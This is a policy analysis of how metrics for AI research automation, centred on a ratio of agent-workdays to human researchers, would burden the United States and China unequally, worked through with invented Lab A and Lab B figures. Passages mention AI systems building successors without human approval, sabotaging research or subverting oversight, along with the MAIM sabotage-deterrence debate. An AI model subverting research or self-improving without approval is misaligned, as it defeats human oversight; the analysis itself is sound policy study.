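# Unequal effects of AI research automation metrics on the United States and China

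## Why would the two governments need a common measure of AI research automation?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI development work that people would otherwise do. It ranges from a programmer asking a chatbot to fix a bug to fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with no human directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work. Some analysts want the United States and China, the two leading builders of advanced AI, to treat full automation, or some point well short of it, as a limit that triggers a response if either country crosses it. To do this, the two governments would need a metric, meaning the quantity they measure, and a threshold, meaning the value at which an agreed or threatened response follows. There is no public record of either government proposing such a threshold.

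### What there is to automate

Developing an AI system is mostly a long series of experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into four stages: finding and choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and assembling the data), running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would reason better if its training data contained more worked proofs. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth the computing time, write the code that adds the proofs to the data, launch a small training run across many chips, watch it for crashes, and work out whether any improvement is real. If it is, someone has to decide whether to include the change in the next big training run, where a mistake costs far more.

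Companies tend to split these tasks between research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write and debug code, monitor runs and build datasets (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). AI began doing the engineers' tasks first. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Fortune (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, the report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, covers an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. One participant from a leading company had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. AI has also shown some ability at the scientists' tasks. In an experiment cited by Chan and colleagues, AI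 systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

A laboratory can use AI for nearly all of its coding while people still make almost all of the decisions about what to try, so its level of automation depends on which task is measured.

Full automation would remove that ambiguity because no people would be involved. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark has written that each Claude model might one day be built by its predecessor without human involvement, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. The passage comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and also appears in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *When AI builds itself* adds that the company has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

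### Why many expect progress to speed up

The basic reason is that software, unlike people, is easy to copy. A laboratory with one AI system that can do a researcher's job can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. The copies improve the system, and the improved system does the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

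Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether the loop would lead to runaway progress. Some expected each round of automation to make the next easier, so that progress compounds. Others expected automation to go just as far but each improvement to bring a smaller gain than the last, so that capabilities level off. Still others expected people to stay necessary, either because some tasks resist automation or because progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

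The idea that stubborn tasks set the pace has a simple formula behind it, Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes people as long as before, the whole process goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take *s* = 100. With 90% of the work automated, research goes about nine times faster. With 99% automated, it goes about fifty times faster. Nine percentage points on the metric correspond to more than a fivefold change in speed, which is awkward for anyone trying to place a threshold. Chan and colleagues warn of the same thing in words: automating one last human bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically and barely move the figures. (The formula leaves out computing power. Extra AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, and that could hold the speed-up well below these numbers.)

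*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably overstates worry in the field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through referrals. Academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

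Even if this argument is unsettled, a government has a problem if it thinks a rival might be the first to automate AI research in a way that compounds.

### A line with sabotage behind it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from that fear. It concerns superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons fast enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of the system, which would harm its rivals too. No promise of restraint would reassure those rivals, but they could interfere, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide and on companies with poor security. The paper therefore predicts that states will sabotage a threatening project before it finishes, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Responses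 would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

Most AI projects would not justify any of this, so the proposal depends on identifying the threatening ones. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than today's AI-assisted kind. In the proposal's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher get through a decade of progress in a year. Hendrycks later gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, a threshold that provokes a serious response.

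*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development, criticises this red line using tests from deterrence theory. A usable red line must lie across every route to the unwanted act, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Fully automated research does badly on these tests. Each new model helps researchers a little more, so a state can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. A laboratory can also advance without aiming to automate research, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Once thousands of AI systems are doing research, there may be very little time left to react. The strategy is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure inspections, but the deterring state needs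 those inspections to monitor the line on which the threat depends.

Even with a clear line, it is hard to tell from outside whether a country has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines an American analyst who sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud service. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake by counting chips and missing a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American counterparts.

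Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a useful red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Laws also use imprecise words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. MIRI's essay says a recursion might happen too fast for any response, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider long enough to intervene.

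The comparison with cyberattacks seems weaker than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Everyone can see a blackout, but AI research automation increases gradually inside companies. The leading companies have all automated part of their research already, so a state that receives a vague threat cannot tell whether this year's ordinary work counts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, where a strike either happens or doesn't, though he also grants that ambiguity can deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a threshold because the term has too little meaning, and they want the two states to sharpen their lines through continuing talks. Those talks would need terms that both sides use in the same way, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon the states need them.

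MAIM may also never take hold. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then mount serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down, for a combined chance of roughly 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but the case for a common measure doesn't depend on them, because a negotiated limit would also need a definition.

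An agreement would need a more precise measure than a threat would. Vagueness can strengthen a threat, because a cautious rival will stay well clear of whatever might trigger it, but each party to an agreement has to know whether it is complying and then convince the other side. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) records that in November 2026 President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi. Neither phrase specifies what would be measured.

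Existing wordings also differ from one another. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Field and colleagues quote it as evidence that many decision makers already treat self-improvement as a red line. A laboratory would break this rule if its model adjusted part of itself overnight without approval, even if hundreds of people still did the rest of the research and the laboratory was far from recursive self-improvement.

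### Fourteen candidate metrics

The fullest catalogue of things to count comes from Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen metrics in four families.

| Family | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental: tests on AI systems | AI performance on AI research tasks; the same performance against that of humans and of human–AI teams; trials of whether oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly reduction in the computing power needed for a given level of performance |
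| Survey: questions to staff | Researchers' views on their AI use and productivity gains; the extent of AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational: records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; the rate of defects in AI-produced work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research |
| Organisational: structure, spending and rules | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power divides among activities; capital share, which is spending on computing power as a percentage of all research and development spending; lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval |

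Ten of the fourteen metrics concern how far automation has gone. The other four (the sabotage trials, the misalignment tests, the defect rates and the subversion incidents) concern whether people can still oversee the research. The fourteen do not include a direct ratio of AI labour to human labour, though it is an obvious candidate.

The catalogue is intended for companies, researchers and policymakers who write reporting rules, not for rival governments. It recommends reading several metrics together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. It also notes that companies would gather most of the figures themselves, might define the categories differently, and could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that feared foreign sabotage would have an even stronger motive to understate it.

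### Three ways for a metric to be unequal

The same metric and threshold can burden two countries unequally. In a hypothetical example, Lab A has a lot of compute (computing power) and Lab B has little.

The most visible inequality is in who crosses the threshold first. If the threshold is a fixed number of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human input) doing research, one lab can reach it years before another simply because it has the chips to run them.

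A metric can also affect the two countries unequally if one has to give up more than the other to stay below the threshold. Under a cap on the share of research that AI may do, a laboratory with few human researchers loses more than one with many, because it has fewer people to do the rest.

Being measured may also reveal more about one side than the other. Chan and colleagues, for instance, expect leading companies to publish their yearly gains in computing efficiency as advertising, and lagging companies to hesitate because the figures would show how far behind they are.

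The same metric can burden the two countries in different ways. A count of agents, for example, might stop Lab A first but require Lab B to open a data centre whose size it had kept secret. A claim that a metric "penalises" one country is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of penalty.

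## How do the two countries differ in researchers, computing power and laboratories?

Computing power is the largest measured difference between the two countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The estimate dates from October 2026, relies on customs records, and includes chips that China makes itself.

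China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI has also grouped AI chips by owner, and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, measured in calculations per second. That is less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but puts the Chinese share at about 11%, because it measures gigawatts of electricity instead. Most of the difference is probably due to Chinese data centres using less efficient chips, which draw more power for the same work.

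Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total near 2 million. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have about 12%. The low and high smuggling estimates would make that share 9% or 17%. These shares are rough because the sources use different methods, but they give a sense of how much undeclared chips could matter. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

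A laboratory's research compute differs from all of these quantities. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the top laboratories were not yet using most of the world's AI compute, and part of what they do use goes to serving customers. According to Stellar Moments, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team has suggested that American compute for cutting-edge research may be 10 to 100 times China's. This is an informed guess, but if it is even roughly right, the gap in research compute is wider than the national gap of about seven to one. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that, at the event where he made this estimate, Lin said Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has plenty left for exploring future designs.

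### What the chips cost and what they can do

American and Chinese buyers also get different chips for their money. Epoch AI compares Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, with Nvidia's B300, which on paper does 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second. Huawei's chip has no authoritative price, so Epoch assumes about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much computing power from Nvidia, and Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

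The disadvantage may be smaller for running agents. A chip has to keep rereading a language model from memory as the model generates output, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. However, Huawei can make few 950DTs because they need high-bandwidth memory, which China can barely produce yet. Epoch expects 950DTs to make up only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei produces in 2026.

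That whole output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For the next few years, China's share of world compute will therefore depend heavily on how many American chips its companies can buy, smuggle or rent.

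### What American chip controls do to Chinese research

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026, it has reviewed exports of somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Guidance from May 2026, summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirms that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even to their offices in other countries.

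Chinese laboratories could get round this by renting Nvidia chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, and training models on them without importing or owning any. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes how the Singapore-based company Megaspeed supplied Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters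 or a parent company in China. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, summed over a data centre and any others linked to it. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of Horinger's computing power.

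Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American buyers.

None of the estimates of China's share of world compute would register the effect. One assigns chips to the country where they end up and another to the nationality of the owner, so a foreign-owned chip in Malaysia that a Beijing laboratory rents belongs to China in neither. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out rented compute as well. Chinese research compute could therefore fall sharply while China's official-looking 5% or 10% stayed where it was. (Ownership is a poor guide to American laboratories too. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google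 and Amazon.)

How far it will fall is uncertain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas compute. Its competitor Zhipu (Z.ai) missed a planned November release of a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

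These delays have causes besides the controls. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences, and one of the sources in The Business Times partly blames those defences for Zhipu's missed date, which would have been at risk before the rule existed.

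Losing rented chips would probably hurt large training runs most. The skills listed in six Chinese companies' job postings suggest that laboratories often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*). DeepSeek may be less affected than most. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Huawei had allocated the company 16,000 Ascend 950s, and that it needed them less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

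### Researchers: the country and the laboratory

Whether China has fewer AI researchers than the United States depends on whether one counts the country or the laboratory.

Neither country has a settled count of AI researchers, largely because there is no settled definition of one. A count of people who publish at AI conferences misses staff at secretive companies, while a count of AI job titles includes thousands of people who build products and do no research. The available evidence doesn't point to a national shortage in China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a "deep bench of AI engineering talent" among China's strengths. Liang told the investors that talent was no longer scarce, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports the same message from the minutes.

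Individual laboratories can still be small. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* cites an analysis of 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models. More than 70% were under 30, and more than 70% had no doctorate. The count stops at the models of early 2025 and DeepSeek has grown since, so 172 is a minimum for its current staff. Research headcounts that use a common definition are not publicly available for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, so any ratio between an American and a Chinese laboratory's research staff is currently an estimate.

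Liang complained to the investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products are built on), while the United States had "maybe three". In a hypothetical case where one country has three laboratories of 2,000 researchers each and another has twenty of 300, both countries have 6,000 researchers. They would differ nearly sevenfold on a metric measured by laboratory, but not at all on one measured by country.

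Who counts as a researcher can change the figure almost as much. In the translated minutes that Momentum Works published, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, which means writing or grading the examples from which a model learns. American laboratories spend heavily on such data, and Liang says that DeepSeek can't afford to match them. If an American laboratory pays a contractor for this work, its research headcount excludes the labellers, while DeepSeek's includes them.

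Pay is the least documented of these differences, though job advertisements give indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues found that in June 2026 American laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese ones for 1.6. The Chinese figure rises to 3.4 if postings with no stated requirement are excluded rather than counted as zero years. Younger staff usually earn less, but the postings don't show how much less. Chinese companies also have less money for salaries. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

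### The gap between the best models

The models are surprisingly close given such a difference in resources. The website *US vs China* quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, down from a gap of between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The March figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, so it reflects users' preferences in chatbots more than a model's usefulness as a researcher in a laboratory.

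Estimates in units of time look less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Both kinds of estimate compare released models, and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, thinks this makes China look stronger than it is. Stellar Moments reports his argument that Chinese companies publish their models and do well on visible benchmarks, while American laboratories keep their most advanced models private, so the true gap may be growing. His point is especially relevant to research automation, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research long before outsiders can test it.

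### What Chinese laboratories disclose about automating research

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, made the most specific disclosure, describing its own research process when it released its M2.7 model in March 2026. A researcher on its reinforcement-learning team, which trains models by rewarding good results, starts by discussing an idea with an AI agent. The agent then surveys the literature, prepares the data, runs and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes the code. People step in for "critical decisions and discussions". MiniMax says the model does 30–50% of the workflow.

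In another case, MiniMax had M2.7 work alone on improving the software around a model that writes code. M2.7 went through more than a hundred rounds of analysing failures, changing the software, testing it and keeping or undoing the change. Performance on the company's internal tests rose by 30%. MiniMax expects this kind of work to move gradually towards full autonomy.

These figures come from a product announcement, where a company has reason to make its model sound capable. The 30–50% figure covers only one team, and MiniMax doesn't explain how it weighs the steps. It doesn't show whether MiniMax is ahead of or behind Anthropic, whose figure of more than 80% concerns merged code. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu appear to have published nothing as specific.

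DeepSeek's position is known only from the leaked minutes. In the Momentum Works translation, Liang says the first aim of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one faster. He says AI is already very useful for this, though "it isn't working autonomously yet, only in tandem with people". He also believes that AI can speed up AI research until progress becomes non-linear. Liang has not confirmed the remarks, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond when asked about the transcript, according to Fortune (2026). Still, the remarks are close to what American laboratories have announced openly, which suggests that research automation is a goal in both countries.

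Some Chinese automation is a response to the shortage of chips. SendTech Times describes an agent that ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers built to rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let the same hardware do more work. Automating this task is more valuable to a laboratory that can't buy more chips than to one that can, so a shortage of compute can encourage automation as well as limit it.

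### Lab A and Lab B

Many of the real figures are missing, so this report compares the metrics using two invented labs, Lab A and Lab B. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 2,000 | 300 |
| Yearly cost per researcher | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| Research compute | 100 units | 10 units |
| Yearly cost per unit | $100 million | $150 million |
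| Part of research compute that agents use | 12% | 12% |
| Agent-workdays per day | 12,000 | 1,200 |

An agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. One unit of compute supports 1,000 agent-workdays a day, or about 333 agents running around the clock. Lab A gives agents 12 of its 100 units, enough for 12,000 agent-workdays a day, while Lab B gives them 1.2 units, enough for 1,200. Over a year, Lab A spends $2 billion on researchers and $10 billion on research compute, while Lab B spends $90 million and $1.5 billion.

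The assumed tenfold gap in compute is wider than the national gap of about seven to one, but it is at the bottom of Lin's range for research compute, so it is cautious if Lin is right. Lab B's 300 researchers are plausible for a company like DeepSeek, given the 172 contributors to its earlier models. Lab A's 2,000 can't be checked against any published count. The two salaries are guesses, though job advertisements show a difference in the same direction.

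Lab B pays 1.5 times as much as Lab A for the same compute. Buying only Huawei chips could cost it more than three times as much by Epoch's measure of calculations per dollar, or about the same if memory speed limits the work. A real Chinese laboratory uses a mix of Huawei, rented and smuggled chips. A figure of 1.5 is reasonable for that mix, though nobody has measured it.

Two of the assumptions make the laboratories more alike than they probably are. The first is that both laboratories give agents 12% of their research compute, so any difference between them on a metric comes from their size and costs, not from a decision to automate more. The second is that their agents are equally good. If Lab B's models were nine months behind, its 1,200 agent-workdays would achieve less than the same number at Lab A.

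Some results will also depend on Lab A having ten times Lab B's compute but fewer than seven times its researchers. If Lab B had 150 researchers instead of 300, it would have more compute per person than Lab A, and a metric that compares machines with people could reverse their ranking. Neither laboratory represents a whole country. A small American start-up may look much like Lab B, and ByteDance or Alibaba may have far more compute than DeepSeek.

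## Whom does a ratio of AI labour to human labour penalise?

The labour ratio is the number of agent-workdays for each workday of human research staff. It is close to what most people mean by automation, which is machines doing more of the work than people. It looks unfair to the side with fewer researchers, because the same amount of AI labour gives a higher ratio when divided by a smaller headcount. Whether that side reaches a threshold first depends on how much compute it has and on who counts as a researcher.

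### How OpenAI counts agent-workdays

The published figures come from OpenAI, whose 6 September report on its internal use of AI, *Research acceleration* (2026), gave a ratio of 3.1 for mid-August. OpenAI adds up the running time of coding agents across its research organisation, converts the total into eight-hour days, and divides it by the workdays of its human staff. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day. A single agent cannot run that long in a day, but a researcher can run several at once, and those agents can start others whose hours also count. By June 2026, OpenAI's heaviest users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

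The ratio has risen quickly at OpenAI. Before June, its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI update of 18 November put the ratio at 5.7, apparently for October. That was an elevenfold rise, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday per researcher. If the ratio kept growing as fast as it did between the two published figures, it would pass 10 between December 2026 and February 2027. Growth is faster still in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values the same use at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If two governments spent a year negotiating a threshold of 10, a leading laboratory could pass it before they signed.

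The two figures may measure slightly different things. The August figure is per workday of human labour, while The Rundown AI describes 5.7 as a daily average per researcher. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the 5.7 figure both ways. Agents can work at weekends, so if 5.7 is an average over seven days and people work five, the ratio to human workdays is about 8.

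OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its count of agent use covers most but not all coding agents. Both choices lower the ratio. Chan and colleagues would exclude business staff, operational staff and anyone who builds products on existing models from a research headcount. If a quarter of OpenAI's research organisation fell outside a narrower definition, and the agents' hours stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 5.7 to 7.6.

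The definition could matter more in China. If half of Lab B's researchers labelled data, as half of DeepSeek's core researchers reportedly do, leaving them out of the human labour count would double its ratio.

### Running time and research output

An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the ratio as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train a model. Failures are still common. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had risen sharply since March, though this may be partly because researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate.

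Jungco warns against reading 3.1 as a threefold gain in productivity. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind its usage figures because other bottlenecks remain, including compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

Companies could also disagree about when an agent is running. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, counts only active work on a user's behalf. Another company might count every open session. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If that held for OpenAI, counting open sessions would multiply its ratio by five. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents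 were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Over 24 hours, that comes to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays if they are all active, or 18,000 if they are idle 80% of the time.

Even with a common definition, measuring AI labour by running time favours the side with better technology. Suppose Lab B's agents take twice as long on each task as Lab A's, because its chips are slower or its models need more attempts. Lab B then records twice as many agent-workdays for the same research, so it reaches any given threshold after doing less research. Chinese laboratories generally have both weaker chips and somewhat weaker models, which puts them at a disadvantage regardless of how many people they employ.

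A shortage of chips might offset some of that. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff may use, so they can start agents on tasks of doubtful value. A laboratory that rations its chips would probably skip many of those tasks and get more out of each hour of AI labour.

One alternative is to estimate how long finished work would have taken people without AI. Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to Codex's public code by asking AI models how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours of work on 8% of the contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The method would also be awkward to use between rivals, since each would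 have to let the other examine its private code.

### Why compute per researcher decides the result

The labour ratio depends on four quantities:

labour ratio = (agent compute share × research compute × agent-workdays per unit of compute) / human researchers

The agent compute share is the part of research compute that agents use, and the formula assumes that each researcher works one workday a day. For the two laboratories, it gives:

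Lab A: (0.12 × 100 × 1,000) / 2,000 = 6

Lab B: (0.12 × 10 × 1,000) / 300 = 4

Lab B has far fewer researchers but still gets the lower ratio. It has about a seventh of Lab A's staff but only a tenth of its compute, so it has less compute per researcher for running agents (0.033 units, compared with Lab A's 0.05). The rest of the formula is the same for both laboratories, so compute per researcher accounts for the whole difference.

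The claim that the metric penalises whoever has fewer researchers is therefore true only if nothing else differs. Halving a laboratory's staff doubles its ratio, but a laboratory with few researchers may have proportionally even fewer chips, in which case the metric favours it. At a threshold of 10, Lab A crosses when agents use 20% of its research compute, while Lab B crosses at 30%.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the order:

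| Case | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6 | 4 |
| Lab B has 100 researchers | 6 | 12 |
| Lab B's agents need half the compute | 6 | 8 |
| Both laboratories' agents need half the compute | 12 | 8 |

The two laboratories would have the same ratio if Lab B had 200 researchers, which is close to real staffing levels. With 172 researchers, the number who contributed to DeepSeek's early models, Lab B would have a ratio of about 7, higher than Lab A's. Nobody outside the companies can currently say whether a given Chinese laboratory's ratio would be higher or lower than that of a laboratory like Lab A.

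The number of agent-workdays per unit of compute also changes quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so the gain per unit of compute is probably smaller. Even a threefold gain would raise Lab A's ratio from 6 to 18 in a year without new chips or any change in staff. Lab A could instead use the gain to run a stronger model that needs as much compute per agent-workday as before. Its ratio would then stay at 6, although its agents would be doing more of the research.

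### What it costs to stay below the threshold

A laboratory that has reached the threshold can still add agents if it hires researchers in proportion. At a threshold of 10, another 1,000 agent-workdays a day require 100 more researchers.

Hiring the extra people is much cheaper for Lab B. Under the assumed prices, Lab A would pay $100 million a year for the extra compute and $100 million for the extra people, a total of $200 million. Lab B would pay $150 million for the compute but only $30 million for the people, a total of $180 million. Lab B would therefore pay 10% less than Lab A for the same expansion, whereas without the threshold both labs would need only the compute and Lab B would pay 50% more.

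A limit on the labour ratio therefore works like a tax on agents that rises with local salaries. The size of the effect depends on the assumed salaries, but the limit burdens the American laboratory more as long as Chinese researchers cost less and are available to hire. American negotiators could reasonably complain about this even if both laboratories crossed the threshold on the same day.

### Laboratories or countries

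All these ratios are for single laboratories. Calculating them for whole countries changes the result far more than any adjustment in the table. Suppose Country A, home to Lab A, has 20,000 AI researchers and 500 units of research compute, while Country B has 40,000 researchers and 50 units. These totals are invented, and agents again use 12% of research compute in both countries.

Country A: (0.12 × 500 × 1,000) / 20,000 = 3

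Country B: (0.12 × 50 × 1,000) / 40,000 = 0.15

The gap was 1.5-fold between the laboratories but is 20-fold between the countries, because Country B has a tenth of the compute and twice as many researchers. Most of those researchers work outside Lab B, in universities and smaller companies that have little compute for agents, but the national headcount includes them all.

At a threshold of 10, Country A would cross once agents used 40% of its research compute. Country B could not cross with its current compute, because its ratio would reach only 1.25 even if agents used all of it. If Lab B dismissed all 300 of its researchers and gave its ten units of compute to agents, Country B's ratio would rise from 0.15 to about 0.37. A national threshold would therefore fail to detect a lab fully automating its research, which is what a red line on automated research is supposed to catch.

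A ratio for each laboratory would catch it, but companies could stay below the threshold by moving agents from a subsidiary with a ratio close to 10 to one with plenty of staff, or by buying a data-labelling business and counting its employees. Measuring by team would make that harder, but it would also produce far more crossings. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Some teams there had probably passed a ratio of 10 while the organisation as a whole was at 3.1.

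### Headcount as a signal

Governments could also track the number of researchers on its own. Chan and colleagues propose counting them by team and seniority, because a laboratory that needs fewer people for the same research may have automated some of it. The figure is relatively easy to get, since personnel departments already keep the records and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn.

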